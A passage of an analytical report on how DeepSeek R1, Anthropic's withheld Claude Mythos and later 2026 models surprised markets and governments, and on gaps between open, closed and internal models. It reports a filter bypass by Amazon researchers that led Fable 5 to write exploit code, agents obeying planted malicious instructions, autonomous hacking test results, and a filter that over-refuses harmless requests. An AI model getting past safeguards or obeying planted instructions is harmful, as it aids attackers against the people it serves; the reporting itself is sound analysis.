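In the United States, the shock revived an argument over chip exports. Amodei, who had called for tighter controls a few weeks before, said they were now more important than they had been a week earlier. He concluded from reports about DeepSeek's chips that many were still legal to export or had been shipped before the rules tightened, and that some had very likely been smuggled. He argued that the controls were meant to keep China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful systems to need, not to stop a company from getting tens of thousands.

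*Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues from the same model that if better algorithms can make up for weaker chips, export controls can't completely prevent a country from building models close to the frontier. The paper also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was, which supports Amodei's position. Supporters and opponents of export controls could therefore both cite DeepSeek for what they already believed, much as research on focusing events would predict. In April 2025, Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Amodei wanted banned, but it was licensing them again by August.

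On 30 September 2025, eight months after the fall, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published a more careful assessment of R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1. It found that the best American models did better on almost every benchmark, especially in software engineering and hacking. One American model matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average. CAISI also reported that agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

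CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and it compared DeepSeek with models such as GPT-5 that did not exist in January. Its results therefore can't show that investors were wrong about R1's quality at the time, but they do show that DeepSeek's cost advantage was brief. An official body took most of a year to publish the kind of comparison that would have been useful in the last week of January.

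### What OpenAI changed

According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), OpenAI suggested on 29 January that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" OpenAI's models. If that were true, OpenAI would have paid part of R1's real cost. Scientific American later reported that DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success had depended on training it on rivals' outputs.

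On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and for the first time let free users of ChatGPT try one. OpenAI had announced the model in December and planned to release it around the end of January, so the release can't have been entirely a response to DeepSeek, though *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* treats it as one. A week after the release, the company began showing users a more detailed version of the model's reasoning, which looks more like a direct response to R1.

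The larger change was that OpenAI returned to releasing open-weight language models. In an online Q&A on the day of o3-mini's release, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't their highest priority. In August 2025 the company published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Taboga compares this with the way software companies adapted to free software in the 1990s, by giving away one layer and charging for the services around it.

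Taboga also lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the American releases that followed R1, but both families predate R1. OpenAI's reversal is the clearest case of a rival changing its release policy after DeepSeek's success, though the models came out more than six months later.

### Inattention, then a misreading

DeepSeek kept very little secret. By the time the cost figure frightened investors, it was a month old, and the public had been able to use a preview of R1 for two months. Most investors had not been paying attention. When they began to, many mistook the cost of a single training run for the cost of competing in AI, and assumed that cheaper training would mean fewer chips were needed.

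Investors were closer to the truth about competition. Amodei estimated that V3 was about 7 to 10 months behind American models, which was close enough to threaten companies that had expected a long lead. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that analysts had underestimated how fast AI capabilities spread between countries.

Secrecy among American developers did contribute. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, so R1 looked more novel to the public than it was. American developers also kept their training costs private, so an investor who read DeepSeek's report in December could compare its $5.6 million figure only with outside estimates, such as the $79 million that Stanford University's AI Index gave for GPT-4. Amodei wouldn't give an exact figure for his own company's model, even while arguing that V3's cost was normal.

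The case fits poorly with the idea that earlier exposure softens a shock. R1 had the early preview, detailed documentation and free access that supporters of openness recommend, and Nvidia still lost more market value in a day than any company had before. The fall might have been worse without them, but there is little sign that investors were prepared in the weeks before. R1 finally reached the public through a free app rather than its downloadable weights. Clearly stating the training costs of comparable American models in December would probably have calmed the market more than another two months of access to R1.

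## Claude Mythos and the models withheld in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of the argument for earlier exposure than ChatGPT or DeepSeek-R1, because Anthropic had built a capability that the public could not use. Programmers could use the models behind ChatGPT before its launch, and anyone could try a preview of DeepSeek-R1 about two months before the market fell. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and then only selected defenders got access. In June the US government delayed two more releases, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in everyday cryptography.

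| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic begins wide internal use of an early Mythos | Anthropic's staff |
| March | A draft announcement leaks | Staff and, by the end of the month, some partners |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands the programme | About 150 more organisations, once they pass security checks |
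| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on both | No customers |
| 26 June | The government partly relents, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Approved organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The public again from 1 July (Fable 5) |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose cryptographic weaknesses | Not the public |

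### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Early signs during training led Anthropic to expect an unusually capable model, so it held a 24-hour review before wider internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff got an early version on 24 February. Their tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because of these results, the company decided to give the model only to a small number of partners.

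Anthropic's safety rules did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos. The company said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. Outsiders also had little information about Mythos, because Anthropic's latest risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also had to judge whether Mythos was speeding up the company's own research, the danger that most concerns the AI Futures Project. The model had improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend implied. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing research. It concluded that Mythos could not compress two years of progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Withholding Mythos from the public did not limit its use inside the company.

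The public learned of Mythos in March, when Fortune obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described it as far ahead of any other model in hacking. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was also privately warning senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The premise that capability grows out of public view therefore holds in this case, but only briefly, since at most five weeks passed between the start of wide internal use and the leak.

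### The announcement and the bank chiefs

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

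The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they arranged it at short notice, to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Three days later the Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks on the same subject, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. By 16 April, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026), Mythos was adding "a layer of dread" to the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which were otherwise dominated by a war in the Middle East.

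Financial officials were clearly alarmed enough to hold meetings, but "overwhelmed" would overstate their reaction. None of the examples Anthropic had published involved a financial institution. The closest was a browser attack that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the visitor's bank.

The reason for the meeting in Washington is less clear. Anthropic's announcement came out that day, but officials had been hearing about the model privately since at least March, and many of the bank chiefs were already in town for an industry gathering. If the private warnings were enough to prompt the meeting, officials did not need a public shock to act. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic, however, described the decision as its own and said it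 did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend the meeting. Most of Bessent and Powell's other guests were warned about the model but did not get access to it, which is roughly the kind of openness that Christiano defended in 2023. The warning drew attention impressively fast, reaching the top of the banking system in two countries within four days, but that doesn't show whether any bank repaired its systems sooner.

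### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), with a score in April that the trend predicted for around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

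Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, and Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion. First, some published tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that partners received in April. Second, several older benchmarks were too nearly solved to distinguish two very good models, though newer and harder ones could.

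Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and it is much less clear how well Mythos finds them. No public benchmark of that skill still had room for improvement, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had disclosed. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. These increases are weaker evidence for Mythos than they appear, because the $100 million let partners spend far more on searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. One startup also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

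Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was perhaps as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Fewer false alarms are useful because each one wastes time that someone could have spent on repairs.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and found a bigger difference between Mythos and other models in long attacks than in short exercises. Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Mythos completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next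 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment, so the failure doesn't show that such equipment is safe from Mythos. Epoch AI notes that the institute later saw the April version finish Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's, because they had no staff watching for intruders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. But Mythos's scores were still rising when it reached the test's computing limit, so an attacker who paid for more computing might have done better than the institute's testers.

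### A trend that anyone could follow

Mythos was only seven months ahead of a public trend. The institute had been testing the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, first with questions in a chat window and later with attacks that take a person days. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a poll that Axios cited in its March report, 48 percent of security professionals ranked AI agents as the leading route of attack for 2026.

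Some institutions had taken precautions. US officials had been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years, and regulators already required banks to hold capital against operational losses, including those from cyberattacks. But when Mythos arrived, the United States had no settled process for deciding who should get such a model first.

The president signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the government on that approach over the previous ten weeks, which would mean the work began about two weeks after the announcement. By early July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had jointly warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

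Research on focusing events would predict that sequence. One named model with an alarming story prompted more government action in two months than rising test scores had in three years.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data across the internet, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before Project Glasswing began. Mythos then found one minor flaw in the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos could.

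The curl case is the closest this episode comes to a test of the claim that earlier exposure helps. People who had practised with weaker, publicly available tools had little left to fear from a much stronger one. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and older tools did not always help. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

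### What nine weeks were worth

Defenders had exclusive access to Mythos for nine weeks before Anthropic released a public model of the same class, and early partners had it somewhat longer. In April, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. By early June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

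Anthropic wrote on 2 June that the bottleneck was now confirming, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. Some estimates suggested that an average repair took eleven weeks to reach every user. If so, the nine-week head start was too short even for a flaw that Mythos found on the first day. The head start worked best for companies like Google and Microsoft, which can find a flaw in their own product, fix it and send the update to users themselves.

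It did much less for the organisations that most needed it. Power, water and healthcare had few representatives among the first 50 partners. Anthropic named these industries when it announced the second group of about 150 organisations on 2 June, one week before the public release, and each organisation still had to pass a security check. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

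Anthropic used some of the time to make a public version safer. In the announcement of 2 June, it said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. It had doubled the number of people working on them over the previous month. It seems more likely that the 2 June statement was already out of date than that the safeguards became strong enough within a week. If so, the public and Anthropic's competitors had a poor idea of how soon the model was coming.

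Anthropic held Mythos back mainly because of one dangerous skill, but Mythos was a general model, so the public had to wait for its other abilities too. The Center for AI Safety reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work, about twice the share of the next best model. This is only one benchmark, and Fable 5 still failed to complete most of the projects. But critics of delay had this sort of jump in mind when they warned that the public would be less prepared once a withheld model came out.

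### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the company received a government order covering both.

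The order came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use the models anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

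The cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to phrase requests that got past the filters, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 then identified several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Older ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

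If that is right, the government shut down a new model over an ability that anyone could already rent for very little. Officials would have had an awareness gap of their own, mistaking an old ability for a new one because it appeared in a famous model. Anthropic had a strong interest in arguing this, however, and the government has not given an equally full account. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the government's concern. The government's public statements don't suggest that it deliberated for long. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

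This is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan expected of alarmed governments, which can restrict a company much faster than they can strengthen a hospital. Rep. Liccardo's office described the order as a significant new use of a 2018 law in its letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and pointed out that it raised questions for the rest of the American AI industry. Anthropic had long said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in law, and that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new models.

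Defenders lost access along with everyone else. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the withdrawal weakened the cyber defences of American allies. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) put these at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls. Anthropic's account of this step matches his post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access for many of its foreign partners, some of whom had joined the programme only a month before.

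Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. The Commerce Department reversed its decision after 18 days, while New York's schools took over four months to reverse their hasty block on ChatGPT. In exchange, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell them about serious ways around those safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government tests.

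The June order exposes a weakness in staged access. Once a few hundred chosen defenders rely on a hosted model, whoever can switch it off can take that defense away from all of them at any time.

### GPT-5.6 starts behind a list

OpenAI announced its next models on the day of Lutnick's partial reprieve. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack reported that there were about 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) described the release as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. Both relied on Bloomberg, which reported that officials approved the customers one at a time.

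Sol, the best model in the series, was OpenAI's strongest yet at hacking. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on a difficult exploit benchmark while writing about a third as much text. The report came 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Anthropic had expected rivals to catch up in 6 to 12 months. But in OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and parts of an attack but didn't assemble a complete one, and OpenAI judged it to be below its "critical" level of danger.

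OpenAI complied with the request and objected to it in the same announcement. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The general release followed about two weeks later. That was enough time for more testing, but hardly any organisation could have repaired its software so quickly.

By September OpenAI was restricting access on its own account. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its next model, Astra, had reached the critical level. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. In October Anthropic opened a scheme with three levels of access, open to applications from security professionals. The companies had moved from withholding a whole model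 to withholding one skill, which answers much of the complaint that the public has to wait for a model's other abilities.

The companies said that withholding their models would give defenders only a short time to prepare. In August, AI developers and other firms signed an open letter urging organisations to use this "defenders' window" while it lasted. The signatories expected more numerous and more complicated AI attacks within months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

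### A secret about cryptography

The last case of the year concerned mathematics rather than faulty code. Cryptography protects passwords, payments and private messages with problems meant to be too hard to solve. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had shown that Mythos Preview could help find weaknesses in such schemes. One of its two attacks significantly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, but readers of the post knew that similar discoveries might follow.

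On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of classified US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA gave a new reason, that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes this phrase along with the government's assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat. That night, eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call.

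Officials didn't name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed and gave a broad hint. "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography," he wrote in a post (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Those two families protect a very large part of the internet. Other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

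On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several years.

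There is a good argument for this much secrecy. Almost everyone has to switch to the new standards whichever system is weak, and details would help attackers more than they would help a hospital's IT department. The companies also gave the government time to prepare guidance before the news came out. Nobody has reported a leak of the methods.

The argument has limits, though. An organisation with a thousand systems can't replace them all at once and would want to know which to replace first. The NSA also pointed out that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a better cipher won't protect messages that have already been copied. A head start can let defenders fix a software flaw completely, but here it can only protect messages sent after the cipher is replaced.

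In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026) criticised how the news came out. He wrote that the people who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy, and that most academic cryptographers kept quiet. NIST, the agency that sets civilian standards, issued one short statement late on 3 December and did not link to it from its home page. The public had to work from fragments and often confused the secret discoveries with the paper Anthropic had published on Monday.

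Investors had the same incomplete information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. A US official said that people did not have to hoard food. Rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a famous question in mathematics, had already made people nervous, so the warnings probably don't explain all of the price movement.

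Staged access achieved its supporters' main goal in December, since defenders were warned first and attackers have so far received no instructions for an attack. It didn't prevent a discovery shock, and the secrecy may have made the shock worse. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership. On Wednesday night, a bitcoin holder knew that a weakness existed somewhere, that the government took it seriously, and that a well-informed executive had mentioned elliptic curves. Since nobody who knew more would explain, selling was a fairly sensible response.

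## How far closed and unreleased models run ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the dates of their cryptographic discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long either company had been using the models that made them. Such secrecy makes it hard to measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The gap between open and closed models is easier to measure because testers can use both, but estimates from 2026 still range from just over three months to ten months. They differ mainly in which tests they use and in when they count one model as having caught up with another.

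### How to count the months

The simplest method is to look up how old the open model's closed equivalent is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on several hard tests into one score. If an open model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, then

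gap = D − T

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but the formula doesn't use that score. It measures only how long ago closed models passed the open model's level. Nobody can know how long open developers will need to reach 60 until one of them does.

The formula also gives the gap on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. The gap then grows by a day for every day without a better open model. To account for this, Epoch AI calculated the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, taking the best open model released by that day and finding the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The average gap was four months.

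"Not significantly better" is a generous test. Each model's score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has a margin of error. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose to six months.

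Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this choice can matter. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on a strict reading Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. If that difference counts as a tie, and so do the differences from the slightly higher scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with the frontier as it stood in January, and the gap falls to about two and a half months.

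Epoch AI also found that the best closed models led by an average of 8 points over the same five months (90 percent confidence interval, 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The strict figure of six months is therefore closer to the trend than the headline figure of four, and more useful to someone who wants to know when an open model will really match a closed one.

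In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported a gap of three months. The precise estimate was an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely over that period. An open model took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. The later figure of four months lies well inside the earlier interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, so the headline figures are poor evidence that the gap grew.

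### Why public and private tests disagree

In May 2026 the US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, twice Epoch AI's figure from the same month. CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing, in which the models are students and the tasks are exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

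p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests, by contrast, put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their questions. V4 Pro scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 in one mathematics competition, but 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

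Familiarity with the questions is only part of the explanation, because a test also stops distinguishing between good models when they all get nearly everything right. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, the open model, GLM-5.2, scored 97.8 percent and Mythos Preview 95.0, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1, a gap that the tournament scores don't show.

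A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks compared public and private tests directly. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, usually at steps of 5 percentage points. Open models lagged by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The most likely reason is that open developers tune their models more heavily to public tests, perhaps partly by failing to remove the test questions from their training data.

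The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. Some testers run Chinese models through other hosts instead of the developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and those hosts' copies may perform slightly worse. Some closed developers had also had partial access to tests that count as private. But the gap in ordinary work could be larger than any benchmark shows, because the biggest closed developers have more business customers and learn from what those customers do.

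### The gap in hacking ability

The estimates for hacking are closer together. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, narrower than the 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI couldn't tell why GLM-5.2 stalled in the longer simulated attack. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going, which would hold it back in other work too.

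CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models. In its tests, GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking and the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall ability, so it was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. Epoch AI found the opposite. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a hacking gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October, compared with a general gap of four months in May. These results don't show that hacking skills spread unusually fast or slowly. Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill with little connection to hacking.

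GLM-5.3 had seemed much closer to the frontier when Z.ai announced it in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai thought the model was so capable that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. A model can be nearly as good as its rivals and still be six months behind if the frontier has moved slowly. After a sudden jump, a model can be a short time behind and still be much less capable. Mythos Preview beat Epoch AI's trend by seven months in April, so an open model that matched an ordinary closed model from early April would have been two months behind in June by the calendar, but seven months of normal progress short of Mythos.

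AISI warned that it could not predict from its July figures whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the first sign. In the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But in 41 exercises in writing exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20.

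| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 (3.5 before rounding) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 (6 on the strict test) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a general index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall, and in hacking | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
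| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public tests, and private tests | 4 to 6 public, 8 to 10 private |

The gap also changes over time, which a single average doesn't show. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, argued that the gap moves in cycles. One company finds a way to make models much more useful, as OpenAI did with reasoning, and pulls ahead. The others then work out what it did and catch up. The analysis of 17 benchmarks fits this account fairly well. The gap it measured was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when open developers had just learned to copy reasoning models, and has grown since. For 2026, a reasonable summary of the gap is four to eight months, with the higher end more likely for new and difficult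 work.

### What the comparisons leave out

Published comparisons mostly cover models that anyone can pay to use. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low, partly because it can score only models with enough public results and leading companies don't always release their best. An open model trails a company's best internal model by this gap plus the gap between the company's public and internal models, but only the first is routinely measured.

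CAISI could include Mythos Preview because it had access to the model. Its results suggest that the gap between internal and public models also depends on the subject. Mythos Preview scored 80.1 on PortBench, barely above the 78.0 of the publicly available GPT-5.5, but it was far ahead at writing exploits. A company may therefore have a long lead in one skill and almost none in another, so a single number of months would not describe its lead accurately.

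Staff can also do more than the public with the same model. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request. They may also let a model read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. This part of the gap remains after release because customers get the model with its filters and without those permissions.

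### How long companies have kept models back

The clearest evidence comes from a few known delays. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after the main stage of its training. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company kept secret for ten months. News of a project called Q* appeared by November 2023, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

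Both figures somewhat overstate how long a finished product sat unused. After the main stage of training, a developer still has to test a model and teach it to follow instructions. Q* in 2023 was also presumably cruder than the o1 that customers got. But in each case outsiders could have learned much sooner that a much more intelligent model was possible or that training a model to reason worked.

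Mythos is the best-documented recent case of an unreleased model running ahead of public ones. Anthropic's staff had an early version 15 weeks before the public got a model of the same class, though outsiders could read test results six weeks after staff got access. The 15-week delay was about half as long as GPT-4's.

Shlegeris has also tried to estimate how much company insiders know that outsiders don't. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know *n* months later. Thinking only of information that would help make AI go well, he guessed that he would be indifferent between the two at *n* = 2.5. The median answer from the company employees he asked was similar.

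The 2.5-month figure is not an estimate of how far internal models are ahead. Shlegeris thought the most valuable secrets were about how companies train models to behave well and prevent misuse, and ranked knowledge of the models' abilities second. An employee also learns only one company's secrets. Shlegeris already talks to AI researchers all the time, so someone from a school board or a hospital would gain far more than 2.5 months from the same job.

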